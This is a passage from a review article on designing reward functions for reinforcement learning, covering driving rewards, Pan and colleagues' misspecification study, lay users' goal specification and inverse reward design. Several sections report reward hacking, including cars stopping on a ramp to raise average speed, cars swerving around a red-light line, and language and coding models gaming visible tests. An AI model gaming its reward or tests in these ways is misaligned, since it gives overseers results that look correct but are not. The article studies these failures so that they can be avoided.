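The first four rewards fail the check and the last two pass. (For the crowd, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, but their formula and their later results both give −2,342.)

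A car trained on one of the failing rewards would not necessarily crash. Arriving safely always earns more than crashing, so training still favours safe driving wherever the policy can manage it. The fault matters when the policy can't drive safely, as in thick fog, where setting off might still be the best choice under these rewards.

The estimates leave out discounting, although nine of the ten papers used it in training. On longer trips, discounting makes a crash count for even less at the start of the trip. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for about 5% of its penalty.

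### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank all three outcomes correctly and still favour dangerous driving. The driving reward from Muslimani and colleagues, which gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, is an example. To find the point where driving stops being worthwhile, let p be the probability of a safe trip and set the expected return of driving equal to that of staying parked:

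$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The crash probability at this indifference point is 1/6. If the car crashes on one trip in seven, the reward still favours driving.

Knox and colleagues convert such results into kilometres per crash, so that they can compare them with human drivers. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) safe trips for every crash, which is five in this example. The trip that ends in a crash adds half a route. If a safe trip of L kilometres earns S, a crash costs C and staying parked earns 0, the distance per crash is

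$$D = \left(\frac{C}{S} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

For ten-kilometre trips, the example gives (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per crash.

The same method gives 0.11 km per crash for the published intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward. The crowd reward is stricter, but it would still favour driving by someone who crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. This implies that the drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for American drivers in general and one crash per 24,800 km for the harder streets of San Francisco.

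A designer can also use the formula in reverse to find the penalty that matches a chosen level of safety. If a ten-kilometre trip earns 10 points and the target is 800,000 km per crash, the crash penalty has to be about 800,000 points instead of 50. Even the San Francisco rate requires a penalty of about 25,000.

Simply setting the crash penalty this high could stop the car from learning to drive. Suppose an untrained policy crashes on nine trips out of ten. With a penalty of 800,000, driving yields an average reward of about −720,000 per trip and staying parked yields 0, so the algorithm may settle on staying parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves.

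The training software can also shrink a large penalty. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes a penalty of 1, no larger than the reward for arriving.

Finding the indifference point takes only school arithmetic. A road safety regulator can judge better than a programmer how many kilometres per crash are acceptable, but training a car with the resulting penalty requires someone who knows the algorithm.

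### Adjusting the reward until it works

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward. All eight had chosen attributes and weights, trained a system, and changed the reward until they were satisfied with the result.

Trial and error probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward. But it can overfit the reward, as it did in the Hungry-Thirsty study. If the team then compares several algorithms on the finished reward, the one it used during design has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is adjusting hints that are separate from the real reward, or when watching the system has changed the designer's mind about what counts as success.

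Only one of the ten papers stated its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the others, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors. Anyone reusing a published reward needs these details because a reward that is valid at one value of γ can be invalid at another, as with the cup robot.

### When the learner gets stronger

A flaw in a reward function may do little harm until a more capable system exploits it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward and measured how well the resulting policies served the true objective.

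In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway from an on-ramp. The true objective included short journeys, but the flawed reward used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp.

When the reward is average speed, a car can get a higher reward by stopping on the ramp than by merging. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten cars on the motorway drive at 25 metres per second if nobody joins them, and all eleven drive at 20 if the last car merges. Merging gives an average speed of 20. If the last car stops on the ramp and never arrives, the average is 10 × 25/11, or about 22.7.

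With five of the nine rewards, greater capability led to worse results on the true objective. In four of those five, the decline was sudden, so a designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning. The other four rewards did not cause such a decline. In the Atari game, for example, larger networks did better on both the flawed reward and the true objective.

In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, but the system still exploited the difference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains how this can happen in the traffic simulation. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a reward can agree well with the true objective on ordinary driving and fail once training leads the car into unusual situations. The paper proposes discouraging the new policy from entering situations that are unlikely under an ordinary one. This helps only if the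 designer has a reasonable policy to start from, as someone retraining an existing system often does.

Later studies of language models have more mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found that visible reward hacking appeared only above a threshold model size. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding models. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests because their code fitted the visible tests too narrowly. That may reflect a lack of skill more than clever exploitation.

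In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate under a good reward fell from 25.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model to 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Under a bad reward, training did harm at every model size. Stronger learners therefore do not always make a flawed reward more dangerous, but none of these studies suggests that a designer can rely on a larger model to make up for the flaw.

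### Simple rewards and more samples

Knox and colleagues left it to future work to show that a car can learn without unsafe hints. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, came close to doing so. Their reward pays mainly for completing the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in a step. Each factor p is 1 during normal driving and falls below 1 when the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. Collisions and red-light violations end the episode and also subtract T = 1 point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't collect reward forever by repeating the same behavior.

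Roach, a popular driving system for the CARLA simulator, uses a shaped reward. It rewards a car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars trained with this reward learned to wait through green lights, because they would be rewarded for standing still when the light next turned red.

The outcome depended on a technical setting called the mini-batch size, the number of samples that the algorithm averages over for each adjustment. These are CARLA driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for infractions and have a maximum of 100:

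| | 256 samples per adjustment | 1,024 samples per adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's simple reward | 21 | 38 |

A designer working by trial and error with batches of 256 samples would have rejected the simple reward. With batches of 1,024, cars trained with Roach's reward often didn't drive at all, since they also earned points for standing still in a good position. Larger batches let Jaeger and colleagues run more simulators in parallel and use far more experience. Their system scored 31 with 10 million samples and 64 with 300 million, which took eight graphics processors a week. Reproductions of Roach and another reinforcement learning system scored 22 and 7, and a rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

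With the simple reward, the designers didn't have to balance many hints, but they needed more computing and had to know which training settings to change. They also had to adapt the reward to a second simulator, nuPlan, where episodes continue after the car arrives. A car that had finished its route could earn nothing more, so they added a small bonus for every step without a serious infraction. After training on 500 million nuPlan samples, the system scored about 91 out of 100.

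CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' second check. A car that crashes halfway through its route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small on purpose, so that an untrained car would not lose points for starting to drive.

### Practice against copies

Other recent systems learn by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control the surrounding cars. This exposes them to situations that recordings of human driving rarely contain. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a self-play planner that started near the edge of the road steered back into its lane, while a planner trained to copy human drivers drifted off the road.

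The largest such effort is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025). It covered 1.6 billion km in ten days of training, then drove more than 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen built a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). Its reward, modelled on Gigaflow's, gives the car 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and, at the strictest setting, subtracts 1 + 0.1v for a collision at v metres per second.

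Knox and colleagues' method gives a rough indifference point for this reward too. Without discounting and the small terms for comfort and lane position, a full trip earns 2 points, and a crash halfway at 10 metres per second earns 4 × 0.25 − 2 = −1. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked if the probability of such a crash is below 2/3. Gigaflow learned to drive very safely in its own traffic with a reward of this kind. The indifference point compares driving only with not driving, so it does not predict how often the trained car will crash.

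These systems do much worse in unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies for 100 billion steps, or about 300 years of driving. One reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and another added terms such as comfort and lane position. Cars trained with the simple reward caused almost no collisions when they drove among copies of themselves. They caused at least ten times as many among cars that followed a standard rule-based model, and more training did not steadily reduce the number. The gap was even wider with the more complex reward.

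*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports more success from changing the training data. In rule-based traffic, the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 43% with 10 training maps to about 3% with 10,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate from 29% to 17%. A designer whose car crashes often may therefore waste time changing the reward when the car needs more varied training data.

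Distelzweig and colleagues note that the simple reward needs almost no tuning but ignores comfort, which collision counts don't measure. On a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, their policy scored 39 for comfort, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner. CaRL's score of 91 came from the same scenarios. Distelzweig and colleagues consider them too easy, because a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can score even higher.

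Sisask and colleagues trained cars in a simulator that represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and the reward penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. These swerves accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched. In most of the others, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which broke CARLA's rule but not the one used in training.

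Sisask and colleagues can close the loophole by penalising any car that runs a red light. Yielding is harder to handle because they have not yet found a general rule that a program could use to judge whether a car has yielded, though any driving instructor can tell. Their reward has no term for yielding, and in tests the cars behaved almost identically whether or not they could see the line where they should give way.

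## Lay people specify tasks for robots

Peng and colleagues' claim is about lay users, but nearly everyone in the studies described so far had at least a background in computing. Two studies from 2025 recruited members of the public, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 409 people programmed a simulated household robot. Their programs were correct 60% of the time when they only had to name the robot's goals, and 72% of the time when they listed its actions step by step. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a much smaller group wrote both goals and numerical rewards. They got the rewards right at least about as often as the goals, but found rewards harder work.

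### Four interfaces for one robot

Ayalew and colleagues recruited their participants online. About a third had taken a programming course or tutorial, and 7.6% had any experience of reinforcement learning. The robot could move around a house with four rooms and carry things. Each participant used one of four interfaces and worked on three of ten tasks, such as moving a toy from an unknown room to the playroom or leaving any room that a person enters. In every interface, people built a program by dragging blocks together on a screen:

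- **Step by step:** the user lists actions in order and can add loops and conditions.
- **Trigger rules:** the user writes rules such as "if I arrive at the porch and there is mail in the room, then pick up the mail".
- **Full specification:** the user lists the goals, the actions the robot may try and the facts it should take into account. Together these make up most of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem.
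- **Goals only:** the user names the goals, and the software includes every available action and fact.

The tutorials show how much work the goals-only interface saves. A user of the full specification enters one goal, four actions and four facts to have the robot take a toy from the kitchen to the playroom. With goals only, the whole program is "I am in the playroom and a toy is in the room".

Ayalew and colleagues reasoned that choosing rewards would overwhelm lay users, since even experts struggle with it. Participants therefore gave each goal a high, medium or low priority, and the software turned these into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 for every state that meets the goal. The researchers thought three levels would be enough in a home, where people usually have only a few main goals. The software also fixed the discount factor γ at 0.92. Because participants never entered a number, they could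 not make some of the mistakes that trained practitioners made, such as setting a penalty too high.

They could still get the priorities wrong. In one task, the robot should stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person comes in. The table shows what each situation is worth under four ways of entering these two goals, if the values of goals met at the same time add up:

| Goals entered | Alone in the kitchen | In the kitchen with the person | Alone in another room |
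|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the person (high), be in the kitchen (medium) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoid the person (medium), be in the kitchen (high) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Both high | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One high goal: "in the kitchen **and** no person in the room" | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When the person walks in, the robot has an immediate reason to leave only if the value in the last column is higher than the one before it, which is true only in the first row. The fourth row seems to describe faithfully what the user wants, but the robot can't meet the combined goal while the person is in the kitchen, so it gains nothing by leaving. The labels also don't show how the values combine. If they are added together, two medium goals are worth 6 and outweigh one high goal, which a user who takes "high priority" to mean "always comes first" would not expect.

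### Short programs, more mistakes

The researchers ran each program in simulation. If a task had random elements, they ran the program five times from different starting points and counted it as correct only if it succeeded every time.

| | Step by step | Trigger rules | Goals only | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 72% | 68% | 60% | 51% |
| Average length, in blocks | 6.2 | 10.2 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
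| Average time per task, in minutes | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 68 | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Confidence in the program, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Ayalew and colleagues conclude that naming goals is a viable alternative to the usual ways of programming a robot, but that the full specification is not. Programs with goals only were not significantly less correct than trigger rules, but they were significantly less correct than step-by-step programs (p = 0.010), so it is fair to call goals viable but not equal to the usual methods. Programs with goals only were less than half as long as step-by-step programs but took no less time to write, presumably because most of the effort went into working out what to enter.

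People who specified only goals were also nearly as confident as those who wrote steps, though four in ten of the goal-only programs were wrong. An owner's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a robot has the right goal. The true success rates may be somewhat lower than the table shows, because the researchers excluded 53 people who submitted empty programs.

### What went wrong

In the *Supplementary Material* (2025) to the paper, the researchers sort the incorrect programs by type of error. One program could contain several.

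| Error | Goals only | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a situation that could arise | 46% | 25% |
| Listed steps as goals | 34% | 38% |
| Set no clear order of priority | 30% | 23% |
| Chose a goal that doesn't fit what the robot can sense | 20% | 23% |
| Misused "and" | 12% | 8% |
| Left out necessary actions or facts | does not apply | 49% |

When people specified only goals, their most common error was overlooking a situation that could arise, which has little to do with reinforcement learning. In one task, either coffee or mail would appear on the porch, and each had to go to a different place. Several people programmed the robot to move only one of them. This error was about as common among incorrect step-by-step programs (48%) and trigger rules (45%).

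Missing actions and facts explain much of the poor result for the full specification. Zhao, Littman and colleagues had expected this difficulty in *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*. If a user lists too many facts and actions, learning takes too long, and if the user lists too few, the robot may learn a poor policy. For example, someone who wants a robot to cope with bullying might list facts about the bullies but forget the bystanders, who can affect whether the bullying happens. Zhao and colleagues proposed software that would suggest missing items. When users specify only goals, the software includes all the actions and facts from the start. That works in a small house, but someone with technical knowledge has to define them first.

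Listing the stages of a task as goals can recreate the fault in the cup robot's reward. Suppose a participant wants coffee delivered and enters three high-priority goals: being in the kitchen, holding the coffee, and being in the person's room with the coffee put down there. If the values of these goals add up, the participant has written a shaped reward without seeing any numbers. A robot that stands in the kitchen holding the coffee then earns 10 at every step, while one that has delivered it earns 5.

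Some goals failed because the robot perceived only the room it was in and remembered nothing from earlier steps. In one task, it had to carry three pieces of mail off the porch. A natural goal would be "I am in the kitchen and mail is in the room", but the robot would meet it after moving the first piece. A goal that works is "I am on the porch and there is no mail in the room", which requires the robot to return and look after carrying away the last piece. Few people would describe the job to another person this way. Ayalew and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory, so that users don't have to think about what it can see.

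### Where naming goals helped

Naming goals should help most when there are many possibilities to plan for. If a toy may be in any of three rooms, someone who writes steps or rules has to tell the robot how to search them, while someone who names a goal can give the same one wherever the toy is.

The results give this idea some support. Ayalew and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed mainly in one feature. When the robot had to fetch a toy from an unknown room, people who named goals did better than people who wrote trigger rules. When it had to take coffee or mail from the porch to the kitchen, people who named goals did worse than those who wrote either rules or steps. They no longer did significantly worse when the coffee and the mail had different destinations.

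The advantage with the toy is uncertain. The *Supplementary Material* compares the interfaces task by task and lists no significant difference for this one. Each comparison also had only about 30 people per interface, enough to detect only a large difference. There is firmer evidence that people who name goals do worse on some simple tasks. They did clearly worse than both the people who wrote steps and those who wrote rules on two of the ten tasks, clearing the porch and taking coffee or mail to the kitchen.

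### From steps to results

People also give robots too much detail when they are not asked for goals. In *Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression*, Li and Porfirio (2026) asked people online to write instructions for a robot and found that the instructions consistently included steps the robot could have worked out. For example, people told the robot to move to the cereal and then grab it, when telling it to grab the cereal would have been enough.

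Steps that aren't part of the user's goal do no harm until circumstances change. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it still goes to the room first and then has to come back. The nurse wanted the patient to have the medication and mentioned the room only because patients are usually in theirs.

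Their tool turns such instructions into goals. It first removes every step that a later one implies, and the user can put back any that matter. For each remaining step, it asks whether the user cares about the action itself or only its result. Finally, the user says which steps must happen in a particular order. In an early test, the tool removed about half of the steps, and users put few of them back. The shorter instructions also led to plans that worked better in new surroundings. Li and Porfirio describe these findings as preliminary.

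*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* uses a similar question to prepare a numerical reward. The user lists the aims of a task and asks why each one matters, until the answers reveal no more basic aim. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and construction probably wants to save time, and someone who wants to avoid tolls wants to save money. If the quickest route has heavy traffic one day, a reward for avoiding traffic would send the car on a slower route, but a reward based on time and cost can still work. The paper presents the method and its theory but does not test how well lay people can follow it.

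### Goals against score tables

Rani and colleagues tested the assumption that led Ayalew and colleagues to avoid numbers. They showed 15 people short videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger and charging its battery. After each video, participants specified the behaviour in two ways, in random order. For a goal, they chose from a list the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of scores.

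Each row of the table was a fact and each column an action. With six or seven facts and four or five actions, it had between 24 and 35 cells. When the robot takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, it earns the scores in that column for every fact $f$ that is true at the time:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{f \in s} R(f,a)$$

For example, a 50 in the table cell for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points if it ends the task with the suitcase in its hand.

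21 of the 45 rewards were correct (47%), but only 8 of the 45 goals were (18%), although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. Most of the wrong goals included a fact that was true during the video but not at the end. For example, a participant who had watched the robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down might choose "the robot is holding the suitcase". The robot can't meet that goal and also put the suitcase down.

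Both studies found that people describe a process when asked for a result. This does less harm in the score table because, unlike the list of goals, it could represent a process. Points for picking up the suitcase, carrying it and ending the task after putting it down all reward things that happen in the video.

The gap in accuracy between goals and rewards largely disappeared in two follow-ups. In the first, five new participants watched videos that also showed when a fact stopped being true. They got 11 of 15 goals (73%) and 10 of 15 rewards (67%) right. In the second, 15 people specified only the suitcase task and scored each fact, without separate columns for actions. They got 10 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right.

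The share of correct rewards was higher without the columns for actions (67%) than with them (47%), so the second follow-up doesn't support Rani and colleagues' inference that the columns had helped people write rewards. The two shares are also hard to compare because the follow-up used one task instead of three. The first follow-up is more informative about the goals, and suggests that many people chose wrong facts because they had lost track of what was true at the end of the video.

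### Too little detail and too much

Rani and colleagues call a specification correct if the behaviour in the video is among the best possible under it. A correct specification is still underspecified if other behaviours are equally good under it. It is overspecified if the behaviour in the video is the only best one, but a smaller specification would also have singled it out. Size is measured by the number of facts in a goal or the number of non-zero scores in a reward.

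Suppose the video shows a robot taking a suitcase to an office through the left of two equally long corridors. The goal "the suitcase is in the office" is underspecified, because the robot may also use the right corridor. That may not matter unless the owner has just washed the floor of the right corridor. If there is only one corridor, a user who adds "the robot is not holding the suitcase" to "the suitcase is on the office floor" has overspecified the goal, because the suitcase being on the floor already implies that the robot is not holding it.

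Most people gave too much detail, although Rani and colleagues had expected them to give too little. Of the 21 correct rewards in the main study, 16 were overspecified, four were underspecified and one was minimal. In the follow-ups, every correct goal and reward was overspecified.

The definition of correctness slightly favours rewards. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, while a reward that allowed several best behaviours counted as correct but underspecified. Even a table of zeros would be correct, since every behaviour earns the same. Without the four underspecified rewards, 17 of 45 rewards (38%) would have been correct, still about twice the share for goals.

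### Accurate but harder

Participants took 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 seconds to write a goal. They rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 87% found goals easier to specify. They seem to have felt more successful with goals, rating their performance at 14.2 out of 20 against 10.2 for rewards, although they did much worse with goals. Like the participants in Ayalew and colleagues' study, they were poor judges of whether they had succeeded.

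Another 15 people did the reverse task, in which they saw a finished goal or score table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right for 93% of the goals and 91% of the rewards, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Choosing took about as long for rewards (91 seconds) as for goals (83 seconds), and mental demand did not differ significantly.

Lay people may therefore be able to check a small reward function that someone else has written, even if they would struggle to write it themselves. But the test was easy because it gave them three answers to choose from. A robot's owner who reads a flawed reward function has to think of the bad behaviour it would cause without seeing it first.

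### Why the results differ

Ayalew and colleagues found that a simplified form of reward design led to more errors than listing steps. They never let anyone enter a number, so their study can't show that lay people write bad rewards. Rani and colleagues compared numbers with goals but didn't ask anyone to list steps, so the two findings can both be true.

The success rates are harder to reconcile. People who named goals were right 60% of the time in one study and between 18% and 73% of the time in the other. The two groups had different jobs:

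| | Ayalew and colleagues | Rani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people were given | A written description of the task | A video of the finished behaviour |
| Chance events | In many of the tasks | None |
| How they answered | By building a program from blocks | By choosing facts or filling in scores |
| What counted as correct | The right result from every start tested | The facts that end the video, or scores that reproduce it |
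| People who wrote specifications | 409 | 15, 5 and 15 |

The video probably made writing rewards easier. It showed one run from start to finish, so participants didn't have to imagine what else might happen. Failing to imagine other outcomes was the most common error among people who named goals in the household study. The scoring didn't test for this error, because a reward only had to reproduce the run in the video. A reward for going to room 1201 would have passed, even if it sent the robot to an empty room the next day.

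The tasks also ruled out the mistake made by P25 and the designer of the cup robot. Rani and colleagues note that their robots could not get stuck in loops, so no one could write a reward that was best earned by doing the same thing forever. Their 47% equals the practitioners' success rate in the harder Hungry-Thirsty layouts, but the tasks differ too much for this to show that lay people design rewards as well as practitioners do.

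If 10 of 15 people get a reward right, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, so the follow-ups can't establish that goals and rewards are equally easy to get right. Some participants were not complete novices. Five of the 15 people in the main study had taken a course in artificial intelligence, and three called their own knowledge advanced or expert.

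### A policy in a fraction of a second

None of these participants had to pay for training. Both teams used value iteration, a method that calculates the best policy from a complete model of what each action does. It gives every state a value and updates the values again and again. When each action has a certain result, the update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[ R(s') + \gamma V(s') \big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. (In Rani and colleagues' tables, the reward depends on the current state and the action instead.) After the first round, a state one step away from the goal has a positive value. After the second, so does a state two steps away. Once the values have settled, the robot simply takes the action with the highest value in each state.

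Calculating a policy is quick because the household tasks are small. A robot and one toy in a four-room house can be arranged in only 20 ways, since the robot is in one of four rooms and the toy is in one of those rooms or in the robot's gripper. On an ordinary laptop, Ayalew and colleagues calculated half of the policies for goals only in less than 0.05 seconds each, and three quarters in less than 0.65 seconds each.

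A participant who wrote a bad goal could change it and see the result almost at once. The robot never had to practise, so the number of environment steps per run in the formula for the cost of retraining was zero. The remaining cost was human time, about five minutes per task in the household study and one to three minutes per specification in Rani and colleagues' study.

A robot in a real kitchen rarely has a complete model of its surroundings, so it would have to learn what its actions do by trying them. An owner who listed steps as goals might discover the mistake only after a full training run. Ayalew and colleagues kept the robot's skills and surroundings simple to shorten training, and they warn that adding skills takes a lot of computation.

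## A reward that worked in training and failed on new terrain

A reward can work in every situation its designer thought of and still fail later. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer called Alice who builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to cross dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that makes it hurry and avoid grass where possible. The robot does well in her tests, but when it later comes to a field of lava, it drives straight in.

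Alice's preferences have not changed, since she would always have wanted the robot to avoid lava. In Peng and colleagues' terms, this is a state shift, after which an owner might hope to retrain the robot with the old reward. That would not help here, because the old reward does not penalize lava and more practice would only make the robot better at crossing it.

Alice could not have found the problem by testing on more lava-free maps either, because a lava weight of 0, −100 or +100 leads to exactly the same behaviour on all of them. By contrast, practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty study whose rewards failed only in certain layouts could have found the fault by testing more layouts.

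The problem is worse if the robot has to recognise terrain from sensor readings. A classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets may label lava as any of these. The reward for driving on lava is then arbitrary and could equal the reward for reaching the target.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only for the maps she had in mind when she wrote it. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to the behaviour they actually want on the training maps.

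The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a guess at the weights she really has in mind, and M the training map. If w were the truth, the probability that Alice would write w̃ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}$$

- **φ̃** describes the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map, as a list of feature counts. For example, the robot might cross eight squares of dirt and none of grass.
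- **wᵀφ̃** is the return of that behaviour under the guessed weights.
- **β** expresses how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random. The larger β is, the less likely she is to write a reward that leads to poor behaviour.
- **Z(w)** is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by it means that a behaviour counts as good only in comparison with the alternatives.

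Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each guess:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, M) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, M)\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, which says how plausible the weights were before Alice wrote anything.

### Dirt, grass and an unknown terrain

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over eight squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Alice sets the reward to −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, and leaves the weight for lava at 0. The total reward is −8 for the dirt route and −12 for the grass route, so the robot takes the dirt route, as she wants.

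Now suppose the true weight of dirt is −1, that of grass is −1 or −3, and that of lava is −20, 0 or 20, with all six combinations equally plausible beforehand. Let β be 0.5, and let half of the rewards Alice could have written lead to each route. If the true weight of grass is −3, the probability that she writes a reward leading over dirt is

$$\frac{e^{0.5 \times (-8)}}{e^{0.5 \times (-8)} + e^{0.5 \times (-12)}} \approx 0.88$$

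If the true weight is −1, the grass route has a penalty of only 4, and the probability is 0.12. Given Alice's reward, the weight for grass is therefore probably −3, with a probability of 0.88. Neither route crosses lava, so the weight of lava doesn't affect the calculation. Each of its three possible values still has a probability of one third, even though Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0.

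On a new map, the robot can take eight squares of dirt or a shortcut over two squares of dirt and two of lava:

| True weight of lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −42 | −8 |
| 0 (as written) | −2 | −8 |
| 20 | 38 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −42 | −8 |

The written reward favours the shortcut. So does the average over all the guesses, because the possible bonus cancels the possible penalty. Knowing that the weight is uncertain only helps if the robot also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

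$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature counts along the route, and W is a sample of weights drawn from the inferred probabilities. The detour scores higher, at −8 compared with −42 for the alternative.

In practice, taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking one worst case for the whole route, which requires a single sample that is pessimistic about every terrain at once. With separate worst cases, the planner needs only one sample that is pessimistic about lava.

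### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. They measured how often the robot drove onto lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava and did much better than one that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but on the test map the first detected lava as the target and the second detected it as grass. A robot whose reward relied on the first sensor could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

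The harder versions described each square with 50 measurements and had no feature for lava. When the reward was a weighted sum of those measurements, the cautious robot still avoided lava. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target.

The researchers drew the rewards in these experiments at random or set them by hand, rather than collecting them from people writing rewards for their own tasks. The results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes it assumes.

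### One reward per map

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works on all their training maps, and a change that fixes one map often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each map, then combined them by multiplying the evidence:

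$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Suppose Alice also looks at the map with the lava shortcut and writes a second reward that sends the robot on the detour. The numbers in this reward do not have to match those in her first. With β = 0.5 again, the second reward raises the probability that lava is worth −20 from one third to about 95%.

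The researchers selected online workers for their approval ratings, not for technical skill. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the weights of different terrains on five grid maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm moving near a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both ways of working. The researchers then measured regret in settings the participants had not seen. Regret is the return a robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour under the true reward.

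Averaged over both studies, writing a separate reward for each map took 51% less time than writing one for all maps at once, and led to 70% less regret. People also rated it 85% higher for speed and ease of use. Part of the gain might have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the rewards written for all maps at once. This reduced regret, but separate rewards still did better.

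The advantage was smaller in three more grid-world experiments with 80 people each, where separate rewards took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, because with all five on every map people had to balance everything at once anyway, and with only two the choice was easy with either method. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the time saved was not significant, but regret was still lower.

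These results are encouraging for people without training, but the task was easier than real reward design. Participants saw the path the robot should take and only had to find weights that reproduced it, much like the people who watched videos in Rani and colleagues' study. The robot also planned with the average of the inferred weights, without caution. It would avoid lava only if one of the training maps had contained some.

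### Choosing the next map

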